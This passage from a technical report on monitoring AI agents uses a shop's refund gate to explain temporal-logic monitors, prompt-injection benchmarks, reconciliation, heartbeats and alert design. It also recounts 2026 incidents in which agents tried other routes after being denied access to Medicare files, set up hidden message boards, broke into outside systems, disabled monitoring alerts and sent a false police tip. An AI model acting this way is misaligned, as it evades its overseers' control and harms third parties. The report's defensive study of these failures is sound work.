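| Order 88213, $64, one hour earlier | passes | breach | breach |
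| Order 88213, $640, two days earlier | passes | passes | breach |
| Order 88213, $640, one hour earlier | passes | passes | passes |

Even the strictest of these rules would let the agent pay the $640 twice within the 24 hours, because one approval satisfies the formula for both payments. The shop would need another rule that allows only one refund per approval.

The same notation can cover steps that must come after an action, such as emailing the customer after a refund. A receipt can't enforce these steps. A monitor can't report a missing email until the run ends or a deadline passes, since the agent might still send it.

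### Replaying recorded attacks

To find out how well such rules work, Kekatos and colleagues took recorded agent runs from public benchmarks and replayed them through MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic. No agent ran during the study, so the results show when a rule would have raised an alarm but not how an agent would have reacted to being blocked. The runs came from three collections:

- AgentDojo tests whether text planted in emails, files or web pages can redirect an agent. The main analysis used 6,680 attacked runs and 123 benign runs, all with the model GPT-4o.
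- STAC contains 483 attack chains, in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful last step.
- R-Judge contains 571 agent records, 301 of them unsafe and 270 safe.

The team wrote five general obligations, each requiring an approval before one kind of risky action: deleting or canceling something, turning off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. A program sorted the tool calls into these kinds by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tools' names. It recognized approvals the same way, from words such as "confirm" and "approve".

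In STAC chain 395, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then calls `delete`. The program drops the two read-only calls and writes the others as events:

- `@309 approval(395)`
- `@310 destructive(395)`

The number after the @ sign gives the event's position in the log, and the number in parentheses identifies the chain. The approval comes first, so MonPoly reports nothing. Chain 0 has only one event, `@0 export(0)`, and no approval, so MonPoly reports a breach.

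Every chain in STAC is an attack, so the monitor missed an attack in chain 395. The agent itself made the call that the program counted as approval, and the program counted it only because the tool's name contains "confirm". Nothing in these events shows that a person agreed to the deletion. MonPoly applied the formula correctly, but the formula can't correct a mislabeled event.

| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
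|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Benign AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

The 29.3% comes from only 123 benign runs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%. The STAC result is unlikely to come from a bug in MonPoly, because three other implementations flagged the same 347 chains. One of them was a version of MonPoly whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof.

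In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired on that call. A monitor following the run live could therefore have stopped that call in about 70% of these attacks, if the operator was willing to accept the false alarms.

### Why harmless runs set off alarms

None of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so the condition "no earlier approval" was true for every action, and the rules fired whenever the agent used a risky kind of tool. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple list of keywords would have given the same results. The problem was worst in AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, because ordinary banking also involves moving money.

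The online shop would have the same problem if its trace left out approvals. Its rule for large refunds would flag all 200 of them every day, including any that a person had approved.

AgentDojo runs contain no approvals because each has a single user message, which sets the task at the start. Nobody has a chance to approve what the agent proposes later. To see whether the problem was general, the team also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything.

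| Collection | Average user messages per run | Runs with an approval before the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1.00 | 0% |
| STAC | 2.61 | 0.6% |
| τ-bench | 7.08 | 52.5% |

The study reports only the share of R-Judge records that contain an explicit approval anywhere, which was 2 of 571, or 0.4%. The team also searched the users' messages in STAC and found language granting permission in 8.1% of chains, but it rarely came before the harmful step.

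The τ-bench figure shows that traces can contain approvals when a user is present to give them. The agent changed something in 88.7% of the τ-bench runs, and about 41% of those runs had no earlier approval that the search could recognize. Some agents may have skipped the confirmation, and some users may have agreed in words that the search didn't cover. An explicit approval event in the trace would distinguish these cases. τ-bench contains no labeled attacks, so the team couldn't use it to measure detection.

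None of the three main collections recorded timestamps either, so the team could not test time limits on real runs and wrote its own short logs instead. In one, a user gives consent at hour 0 and the agent exports data at hours 12 and 48. With a 24-hour limit, MonPoly flagged only the export at hour 48. This shows that the logic can express such a rule, but not that the rule would catch many problems in practice.

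The rules became more precise when the trace held relevant history. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent often looks up past transactions before it sends money. The team replaced the rule "flag every transfer without an approval" with "flag a transfer if the payee has not appeared in earlier account data". The share of benign runs with a false alarm fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. GPT-4o had only 25 benign banking runs, but the result held across the other models in AgentDojo. In 700 benign banking runs, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. Forged content in a trace can mislead a monitor that relies on such history, although binding each record to the lookup that produced it prevented this in the case the team tested.

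### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. The table applies them to the shop's refund.

| Fields | Example for the refund | What a rule can check with them |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | October 7, 2026, 14:05 | whether the approval has expired |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | refund agent, refund tool, pay refund | who acted and what kind of action it was |
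| `object`, `recipient` | order 88213, the customer's card | whether the approval covers this refund |
| `approval_id` | approval 5521 | which approval the refund relies on |
| `session_id` | session 310 | whether a fact was known before this session |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | order lookup, the shop's own database | where a value came from and whether to trust it |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | not refunded, refunded | whether the action was allowed in that state |

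The three collections record the tool and action, and some runs also identify the object or recipient. They lack timestamps, approval and session numbers, states and trust domains. The team thinks these fields would be easy to add because the harness has them when the agent calls a tool, except `state_after`, which is known only after the call finishes.

The schema has no separate field for an amount, so the shop would have to add one for its $500 rule. An empty field is informative only if somebody had the chance to fill it. For example, an `approval_id` field would stay empty if the agent worked as it does in AgentDojo, with nobody available to approve its proposals.

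The events should also come from outside the harness where possible, since a fault could keep the harness from logging a refund. The shop could get its refund records from the payment processor's ledger and its approval records from the system where employees approve refunds.

### Monitors that check before each action

Three other systems from 2026 apply similar rules while the agent is working, so they can block an action as well as report it. One is VIGIL, from Li and colleagues. Another, C-Trace, was built to enforce European data protection law (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026, *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*). The third, LeanGuard, enforces the policies of businesses such as shops and airlines (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026, *LEANGUARD*).

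| System | What its rules specify | When it checks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL, by Li and colleagues | required steps, their order and the values passed between them | before each call; at the end of the run for steps that must follow | found 69 of 72 runs with violations; flagged 8 of 80 without |
| C-Trace, by Kahani and colleagues | consent, purpose, data use and deletion | at every tool call and model message | blocked every violation when data labels were exact |
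| LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues | permissions, required conditions and earlier steps | before each tool call | no forbidden call ran, compared with at least 33 without it |

VIGIL starts from skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a type of task. A language model translates the written rules in a skill into a small formal language. From then on, ordinary software makes the decisions. For a rule that a refund needs an earlier approval, it builds one condition for each event in the trace:

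$$\bigwedge_{e}\Bigl(\text{refund}(e)\rightarrow\bigvee_{e'\prec e}\text{approval}(e')\Bigr)$$

Every refund event $e$ must have at least one earlier approval event $e'$. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true, checks the recorded events against this rule. If the rule fails, the solver shows the operator which refund lacked an approval.

On the 152 labeled runs, VIGIL found 69 of the 72 violations (95.8%), and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Two systems that judge each action as it comes up found 34 and 40, and a language model that read the whole trace found 48. VIGIL's advantage was much smaller on two benchmarks in which a single action usually reveals the violation.

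The 89.6% would be lower in most real deployments because almost half of the test runs contained violations. Suppose the shop's agent had 2,000 runs a day and skipped a required step in 20 of them. At the same error rates, VIGIL would find about 19 of the 20 but also flag about 198 good runs, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Rules that an expert wrote and tested for one shop might do much better than rules translated automatically from many different skills.

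Li and colleagues also tested VIGIL on 216 runs of published skills from companies such as Nvidia and Databricks, replacing the outside programs with stand-ins that only logged commands. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the team confirmed 34. In one, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if the company's command-line program was missing or older than version 0.292.0. The agent's version check didn't return a suitable version, but the agent issued deployment commands anyway. Other skills in the same package included deployment instructions that didn't mention the version rule.

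C-Trace uses four fixed rules. The agent must have consent before it uses personal data for purposes such as marketing, it may use data only for declared purposes, it may use only the data it needs, and it may not disclose a person's data after that person asks for deletion. One test agent was a shopping assistant that could issue refunds and send marketing emails. If a customer wrote that they had consented to marketing the day before, C-Trace didn't count the message as consent because only the application's own consent system could create a consent event, so the marketing email was blocked.

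C-Trace blocked all violations in 1,600 attack dialogues across four agents and raised no false alarms in 400 benign ones when it had exact labels for the personal data in each event. This mainly confirms that the rules work as written, because the team used the same trace and policy to define violations. When the team randomly removed 10% of the labels, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the agent and the rule. With 50% removed, up to 60% got through. Checking the rules took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, so labeling accuracy is a bigger obstacle than speed.

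LeanGuard's rules are written in Lean, a language for writing programs and proving statements about them. A language model drafts the rules, and people review and correct them. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program that evaluates the rules follows their formal meaning. The program also denies a call when data a rule needs is missing or malformed, so an empty result can't count as permission the way it did in Rajiv's scanner. A customer's confirmation covers one exact action and works only once, which would stop the agent from paying the $640 refund twice.

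The team tested LeanGuard on 278 customer-service tasks with each of five Qwen models. Without it, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the rules and changed something, 17 of them because a required earlier step was missing. By design, LeanGuard passes on only the calls its rules allow, so no forbidden call ran when it was in use. Its logs also record how often agents tried to skip a step. In two sets of guarded runs, it stopped 338 attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation, though some were repeats.

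The effect on task success depended on the deployment. When LeanGuard explained each refusal to the agent, task success was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without LeanGuard, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate security test, the agents could only read data. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on benign tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required the agent to change something. In the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, benign success stayed at about 75%.

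### Missing rules and rules about meaning

Most of the STAC attacks that Kekatos and colleagues missed ended in actions outside their five categories, such as changes to a calendar or a spam filter. Sometimes nobody has written the rule down. Li and colleagues describe a set of software-testing skills in which a memory checker works properly only if the agent turns off the memory limits of two other tools. Each skill covered its own settings, but none stated this rule, so the team had to derive it from the checker's documentation before VIGIL could detect the problem.

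Translating a written rule can also change it. One skill restricted bulk calendar changes, but VIGIL's language model left out the word "bulk", and the monitor then flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. If VIGIL can't translate a rule into terms that match the run, it reports the rule as unsupported. An operator should treat an unsupported rule as unchecked, not as passed.

LeanGuard's proof establishes that the software follows the rules, but the people who review the rules can still leave one out or get one wrong. Reasonable people can also interpret legal rules differently. When Kahani and colleagues had a language model judge violations from the text of the law, it agreed with their test on 99% of cases about unnecessary data but on only 71% of cases about consent.

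Rules about meaning are harder still. The shop can write a formula for "a person approved this refund", but not for "the customer's story makes sense". This is one reason the five general rules flagged so few of the unsafe R-Judge records, many of which involved bad advice, false information or private details in text. LeanGuard had the same limitation. For customer-service and travel attacks whose harm lay only in the agent's reply, it lowered the success rate from 41.0% to 30.2%. A model can attempt such judgments, with the error rates that Feng and colleagues measured. Some rules can't be decided from the trace at all.

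A missing event is evidence of a missing check only if the trace is complete. In one run that VIGIL misjudged, the agent's instructions required it to check an archive before deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that created the archive and deleted the file without the check. The trace contained only the call to the script, so VIGIL couldn't detect that the script had skipped the check.

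The monitor can also make mistakes without anyone noticing. In an early version of their study, Kekatos and colleagues treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an approval, meaning to catch words like "acknowledge". But this also matched tools named after the messaging service Slack, such as `invite_user_to_slack`. 595 calls were wrongly counted as approvals, and each switched off the rules for the rest of its run. After the team corrected this, detection of successful attacks in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. They found the mistake while validating their results, but in daily use the only symptom would have been fewer alarms.

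## Alerts that fire when an expected check is absent

A drop in alarms, gate decisions, signals from running software or blocked refunds can reveal a fault, but only if an operator knows how many to expect. The operator can estimate each number in advance and set an alert for when the actual count falls short. Four such alerts would suit the online shop, and each misses some faults that another would catch.

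### Matching refunds against gate decisions

Reconciliation means matching executed actions against gate decisions to find actions with no decision. Suppose the payment processor's ledger lists 2,000 refunds for one day, while the policy check's log lists 1,940 approvals. At least 60 refunds, or 3%, went out without approval.

Subtracting the totals gives only a minimum and doesn't identify the refunds. If the check logged ten of its decisions twice, the 1,940 entries cover only 1,930 refunds and the real gap is 70. If someone counts the day's 20 rejections as decisions too, the gap appears to be 40. The shop can avoid both mistakes by matching individual calls:

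1. The harness gives each tool call an identifier and passes it to the gate and to the refund tool.
2. The gate logs its decision under that identifier. The refund tool sends the same identifier to the payment processor as the refund's reference.
3. A scheduled job takes each refund from the ledger and looks up its identifier in the gate's log.
4. The job reports every refund that has no decision, or whose decision doesn't fit the payment.

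| Call | Payment processor's ledger | Gate's log | What the job reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-501 | $40 | passed, $40 | nothing |
| c-502 | $640 | no entry | missing check |
| c-503 | no entry | blocked, $85 | nothing |
| c-504 | $85 | blocked, $85 | refund paid despite a refusal |
| c-505 | $640 | passed, $64 | amount changed after the check |
| no identifier | $120 | no entry | refund from outside the harness |

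If the shop's harness lost a refusal, as Cursor sometimes did, the shop would see a row like call c-504. The last row could come from a script that called the payment processor with a saved password. A refund with a recorded waiver counts as matched because the shop already knows that nobody checked it.

The job has to wait for late records. If 99.9% of the gate's entries reach the log within five minutes, a job that waited only five minutes would wrongly report about two of the 2,000 refunds each day. Waiting an hour would remove most of these false alarms, but if the gate failed completely, the shop would pay about 83 refunds in that hour before the first alert.

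The two lists also need independent sources, here the payment processor and the gate's own log. If the harness wrote both, a call it failed to record would be missing from both, and the lists would still match. OpenAI does something similar with its own agents. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the last automated stage of its monitoring system compares an agent's transcript with network logs and other data before deciding whether to alert a person, though only for sensitive work.

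METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has described a monitor that reviews each action before an agent carries it out. According to the Indian Express, METR found four ways such a monitor could fail. An action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, evade detection, or be wrongly approved by a human reviewer. Reconciliation finds the actions that never reached the monitor. It can't find bad decisions, so it would have missed the failure of Rajiv's scanner, which passed every commit without searching for anything.

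Matching by call also misses an agent that is refused and then tries another way. If the gate blocks a refund on order 88213 and the agent then gets a store credit approved for the same order, each call matches its own decision, so no alert fires. To catch this, the shop would also have to match by order number. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that monitoring systems should treat a denied request followed by another attempt as a red flag.

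### Heartbeats and an alert that always fires

A heartbeat is a regular signal from a working component, and an alert fires when the signal is missing. If a gate crashes or never starts, the missing heartbeat reveals the failure much sooner than reconciliation, which finds it only after a refund has gone wrong.

Operators can set up such an alert in Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system that collects numbers from running programs at short intervals and tests them against rules. A rule that fires when the gate's decision rate equals zero won't catch a crash, because Prometheus soon has no current rate to compare with zero. The rule then returns nothing and no alert fires, just as when the gate is working.

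Prometheus has a function called `absent()` for this situation. It returns 1 when no current data match a description and returns nothing when some do. The shop could write:

`absent(refund_gate_last_decision{gate="policy"})`

Without the part in braces, any other gate that reports the same metric would keep the alert from firing. The shop needs one rule for each gate it expects to run, so somebody has to keep a list of those gates.

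Prometheus can also stop, and then none of its rules fire. Operators guard against this with an alert whose condition is always true. Many Kubernetes installations include one named Watchdog. It sends regular messages through the whole alerting system to an outside service, which contacts someone if the messages stop. The outside service has to run on different machines, or one power cut could stop both.

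A process can be running and still check nothing. The software that ran Wu's 67 empty checks would have sent normal heartbeats. A heartbeat is more useful if it also describes the work being done. Rajiv's scanner, for example, could have reported how many search patterns it had loaded, and an alert on "0 patterns" would have exposed the fault.

The shop could also have the gate report the time of its last completed decision. With 2,020 requests a day, the gate makes a decision every 43 seconds on average. If requests arrived independently at a steady rate, an alert set to fire after ten minutes without a decision would go off falsely less than once a year. At night, though, requests might average only one every ten minutes, and more than a third of the gaps would be longer than that. The shop would need to set a longer limit at night or send requests of its own to fill the gaps.

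### Planted refunds that the gate should block

A test action is a harmless planted action that the gate should block. For example, the shop could create its own customer account, refund an order placed from that account, and then have the harness request the same refund again. The policy check should block the second refund. If it doesn't, the money goes to the shop's own card, and the shop learns that the gate isn't working.

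Test actions catch a fault that heartbeats and reconciliation miss, which is a gate that runs and approves everything. One test refund would be enough to expose that. Intermittent faults need more. If 3% of calls skip the gate at random, the chance that $n$ test refunds include at least one skip is:

$$1-0.97^{n}$$

With 99 test refunds a day, or one about every 15 minutes, this comes to about 95%. Rarer faults take many more tests to catch, and a skip rate of 0.1% would take 2,995 for the same 95%. If all 99 tests end in a block, the shop can be fairly confident that the random skip rate is below 3%, but not that the gate always runs. There could still be up to 60 unchecked refunds a day.

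The formula assumes that every call has the same chance of skipping the gate, but faults in real harnesses usually occur only under particular conditions. Suppose the shop has a separate tool for refunding several items at once, which handles 60 refunds a day and isn't connected to the gate. Overall, 3% of refunds still skip the check. But if all the test refunds go through the ordinary tool, the chance of finding the fault is zero, whether the shop sends 99 or 9,900.

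One test refund through the unconnected tool would find the fault immediately, so it is better to test every known route than to test the same one many times. The tests should also run under varied conditions. Cursor's lost refusals were more likely during simultaneous calls, and Rajiv's scanner failed only in some sessions, so a test sent alone at 4 a.m. from a fresh session might have missed both. The shop has to rely on reconciliation for routes that nobody knows about.

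OpenAI uses random sampling to look for gaps in the first stage of its monitoring, a set of lightweight classifiers that read a model's internal activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company sends 5% of the activity that passes this stage, chosen at random, for further review. Activity from training runs of its most advanced models and from internal use of Codex skips the classifiers and goes straight to the next stage. At a 5% sampling rate, the classifiers would have to miss 59 similar events for the company to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one, and the next reviewer would still have to recognize it. This sampling is good at finding common blind spots but will usually miss a single serious event.

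### A gate that stops blocking

Since the policy check normally blocks about 20 requests a day, the shop can treat a lack of blocks as a sign of trouble. If bad requests arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of a normal day with none is:

$$e^{-20}\approx 0.000000002$$

A day without a block almost certainly means that the gate has failed completely or that something has cut off the requests. This alert would work for a gate that runs but approves everything, and unlike a test action, it needs no planted traffic. (If the shop does send test refunds, it has to leave them out of the count, since 99 planted blocks a day would hide the loss of 20 real ones.)

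Over shorter periods, a lack of blocks is weak evidence. The shop expects 0.83 blocks in an hour, so the chance of an hour with none is $e^{-0.83}$, or about 43%. The shop has to choose how long to wait after the last block before raising an alarm:

| Time without a block | Chance in normal operation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 43% | about 9 a day |
| 4 hours | 3.6% | about 5 a week |
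| 8 hours | 0.13% | about 9 a year |
| 12 hours | 0.005% | about one every 3 years |

Twelve hours seems like a sensible limit, though the shop would pay about ten bad refunds before the alert fired. A shop that closes its service at night would need a longer limit.

Rate alerts are almost useless for small faults. If 3% of requests skip the gate, the expected number of blocks falls from 20 a day to 19.4, while daily counts normally vary by about 4.5 in either direction. The cumulative shortfall would take about seven months to reach twice the normal variation in the total. Even when half of all requests skip the gate, the fault can be hard to spot. An alarm on any day with ten blocks or fewer would catch it on about 58% of days and give the shop about four false alarms a year.

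The count also has to be narrow enough to show when checks stop in one part of a system. An alert for "no flags this week" might have revealed early that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off on its contractors' platforms, but only if it counted those platforms separately. Flags from the rest of the company's traffic would have kept a combined total above zero.

With an hourly reconciliation, a test refund every 15 minutes and a 12-hour limit on blocks, the shop could expect roughly these times to detection:

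| Fault | Reconciliation | Heartbeat | Test refunds | Rate of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate is down and refunds continue | 1 to 2 hours | minutes | 15 minutes | 12 hours |
| The gate runs but approves everything | never | never | 15 minutes | 12 hours |
| A random 3% of calls skip the gate | 1 to 3 hours | never | within a day, with 95% probability | months |
| One tool has no gate | 1 to 2 hours after its next refund | never | only if a test uses that tool | months, if ever |

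Reconciliation and test refunds together cover all four rows, so a small shop that can run only two detectors should probably choose those. The heartbeat is still worth having because it takes few resources and alerts quickly.

### One alert from trigger to test

A detector is useful only if its result reaches someone who can act on it. The shop could specify its reconciliation alert like this:

| Part | Specification |
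|---|---|
| Trigger | a refund has no matching decision or recorded waiver one hour after payment |
| High severity | any such refund above $500, or ten smaller ones within an hour: phone the owner |
| Low severity | fewer than ten smaller refunds: one ticket for the next working day that lists them all |
| Owner | the payments engineer on duty; the head of payments if nobody responds within 15 minutes |
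| Automatic response | hold refunds above $500; let smaller ones continue and record the missing check |
| Restart | the owner releases the held refunds after the gate blocks a test refund, and records why |
| Test of the alert | once a week, add an invented refund with no decision to the job's copy of the ledger and confirm that the owner's phone rings |

An alert's severity depends on the possible harm, not on how unusual the event is. If 3% of checks are skipped at random, about six of the 60 unchecked refunds each day would be above $500, so the owner would probably get a call within a few hours. If the same fault affected only small refunds, the alert would open a ticket instead.

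Companies often don't assign an owner for these alerts. In a survey of 2,050 people who work in IT operations and engineering, 38% said their organization had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty in observing AI was that another team was responsible for it (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The survey comes from Cisco, which has an interest in finding a problem because its Splunk business sells monitoring software. Still, the answers fit what happened at OpenAI before its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

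*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) draws on OpenAI's technical report to describe the warnings before the breach. Weeks earlier, security staff noticed that agents in an evaluation were using a shared software service as a message board, and they advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. When the agents' activity later disrupted the service, OpenAI took it offline. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board. They fixed the weakness they had found, the evaluations resumed, and the agents set up another board. An alert had reached people, but none of them had both all the facts and the responsibility for deciding whether the work should continue.

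This is why the specification includes a line for the restart. Repairing the gate fixes one fault, but the owner also needs to know what went out while the gate was down and whether the same fault affects other tools. Singh recommends that a safety team with the power to refuse a restart review the evidence, and that the company record its reasons.

The automatic response should be modest enough that a false alarm does little damage. Holding 200 large refunds for an hour annoys some customers, but if the response stopped all 2,000 every time a log entry arrived late, the shop would soon turn it off.

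The weekly test has to cover the whole path from the ledger to the phone, because a job can stop running, a password can expire, or an engineer can leave the company and remain on the duty list. Someone or something can also switch off an alert. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI found cases in which its own agents had weakened or disabled alerts in an internal monitoring system during coding tasks. The test should therefore run from a system that the agent can't change.

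### Too many alerts

Each detector adds alerts, and people stop reading them carefully when most are false. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centers. This evidence describes security work in general, so it doesn't establish how people respond to alerts about agents. But there is little reason to expect them to cope better, since judging an agent's action often requires understanding the business as well as the software.

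Reviewing agents' output may even add work. In the Cisco survey, 86% of respondents said AI had sped up their detection of IT or security problems, but 14% said agents had made problems harder to detect and resolve. A common complaint was the time it took to double-check agents' reports.

The shop can prevent much of this by considering false alarms when it sets its limits. An alert after one hour without a block would go off about nine times a day in normal operation, and within a week nobody would answer it. At 12 hours, false alarms are so rare that the owner has good reason to believe an alert. Grouping related alerts also helps. If a fault makes 60 refunds a day skip the gate, the owner needs one alert that lists them all rather than 60 phone calls.

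In larger systems, software checks the detector's alerts before they reach a person. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which screen a model's output for policy violations. These once added 23% to the cost of computing. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more expensive one only on the small share it flags. OpenAI's monitoring also works in stages. The first is deliberately oversensitive. A model then reviews recent activity and an agent investigates the whole case, removing false alarms before they reach a person.

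These stages save people's attention, but each can also lose a real alert. A reviewing model that crashed and returned "no concern" would repeat the fault in Rajiv's scanner, this time in the alert review. The shop's weekly test would catch this if the planted refund had to pass through every stage to reach the phone.

Srikumar and Nguyen suggest monitoring heavily where an agent can do serious harm and lightly elsewhere. The shop could match the 200 large refunds every few minutes and the other 1,800 once a night. The nightly match would find a missing check within about a day, which is acceptable for a $40 refund.

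### Acts that came to light weeks later

People discovered several incidents at AI companies in 2026 only by going back through old records. These incidents are useful for judging how long such discoveries take, although the agents were mostly in tests or training, not in a customer's business.

| Incident | Act | Discovery | Disclosure | Does a source show that a required gate failed to run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
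| Anthropic: fourth break-in during cybersecurity tests | January | August | September 9 | no |
| Anthropic: first three break-ins during cybersecurity tests | from April | late July | July 30 | no; the company had turned safeguards off on purpose |
| OpenAI: Medicare files | June 18 | by August 12 | September 10, to the Australian government | no |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | July | July 21 | no, but behavior monitors were not running |
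| Anthropic: false police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7, to the police; October 9, to the public | no; the instructions allowed form submissions |

None of these sources shows that a required gate failed to run on the action. For the incidents that took weeks or months to find, they show only that no monitoring alarm led the company to the act sooner. These incidents were therefore discovered late, but they are not proven silent skips.

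In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent was assigned to summarize public data on medical spending. When the Australian service denied it access by one route, the agent tried another and reached files that weren't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in Canberra. After a retrospective review, OpenAI had documented the access internally by August 12, up to 55 days after it happened. The company emailed the government 29 days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the access and conceded that it should have responded better.

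Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model shouldn't have. The delay was longer in the best-known example, in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the reported dates of July 18 and September 28, which are 72 days apart. They come from a police statement that repeats what Anthropic had told the department. The White House also said that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, but the White House got this from the company too. The department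 says it heard on October 7, while ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) gives October 8.

The model had been making up and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, from The Pulse of NH, quotes the company as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions", so the problem seems to have been a missing rule. The website flagged the model's false tip as spam, and it never reached the investigators.

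Anthropic's models broke into real-world systems during cybersecurity tests, in three incidents disclosed in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards for the evaluation. A misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment then gave them internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and the partner. A program inside the environment could have exposed the mistake by trying to reach an outside address before the evaluation began. The evaluation would start only if the attempt failed.

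The Hugging Face breach comes closest to a missing check. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its monitors for misaligned behavior weren't active in the evaluations where the incident began. Such monitors watch an agent and alert people, but they don't necessarily block its actions. Diario TI's account describes a gap in coverage, not a crash. A heartbeat rule would have reported the missing monitors only if someone had listed those evaluations as places where a monitor should run.

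Later review clearly has value, because it found acts that no alarm had reported. But the delays came more from when the companies started looking than from how long the search took. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that followed OpenAI's disclosure of July 21. Anthropic went through about 141,000 test runs and published three incidents nine days later, on July 30. Some of those acts had gone unnoticed since April. If Anthropic had run the same search every week, it could probably have found them months earlier.

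A fast search can also leave things out. Anthropic's follow-up (2026) explains that an AI agent did the search and missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they found a fourth incident, from January. According to ITmedia, the police tip came to light only after the company widened its review from cybersecurity tests to tests that use live websites. Reconciliation has the same weakness, because it can't find a refund that is missing from the shop's list.

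Reviewing agent activity afterwards is also expensive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of data about its agents, and that it has informed over 100 organizations of possible unauthorized activity.

Live monitoring was much faster in one case from September. During a training run, an OpenAI model reached the internet through a fault in how its environment handled DNS, the system that translates web addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

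If the shop's policy check failed completely and refunds continued, the shop would pay about 25 unchecked refunds in 18 minutes, probably none of them bad, and about 1,440 bad ones in 72 days. It might recover some of that money, but nobody can reliably recall a confidential file that an agent has passed on. Nightly or weekly review is soon enough for mistakes that the operator can still correct by then. An agent that can expose private data or send false information to the police needs a gate before the action, and an alarm within minutes if the gate is missing.

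The 18 minutes come from one case that OpenAI chose to publish, so they aren't a typical response time. OpenAI also replayed its record of the Hugging Face incident through its current monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face in the record. OpenAI ran that test itself, on behavior it already knew about, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. The timing of the checks also limits how fast an alert can come. For training runs of its most advanced models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI reviews activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent compacts its context. An agent that works for hours in a single turn could do a lot before the first review. The company says it is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes.

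## What a record must contain to prove that a check did not run

Reconciliation reports a refund as unchecked if it finds no gate decision for that refund. That report is wrong if the gate ran but its entry was lost. An operator who stops unchecked actions, records skips or looks for them from outside therefore needs to know when a missing entry means the check did not run.

### Complied, violated or undecidable

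In *Auditable Agents*, published in April 2026, Nian and colleagues set out what an auditor needs in order to judge an agent's action afterwards. They name five dimensions:

- **Action recoverability:** the log shows what the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** the log includes the phases around the action, such as retries, refusals and approvals.
- **Policy checkability:** the log has the fields an auditor needs to decide whether the action followed a rule.
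- **Responsibility attribution:** the auditor can trace the action back through every agent, tool and person involved.
- **Evidence integrity:** the auditor can tell whether anyone has altered the log.

Policy checkability matters most for silent skips. When an auditor applies a rule to a log, the verdict can be "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". It is undecidable when the log lacks information required to apply the rule, and adding more entries of the same kind won't change that.

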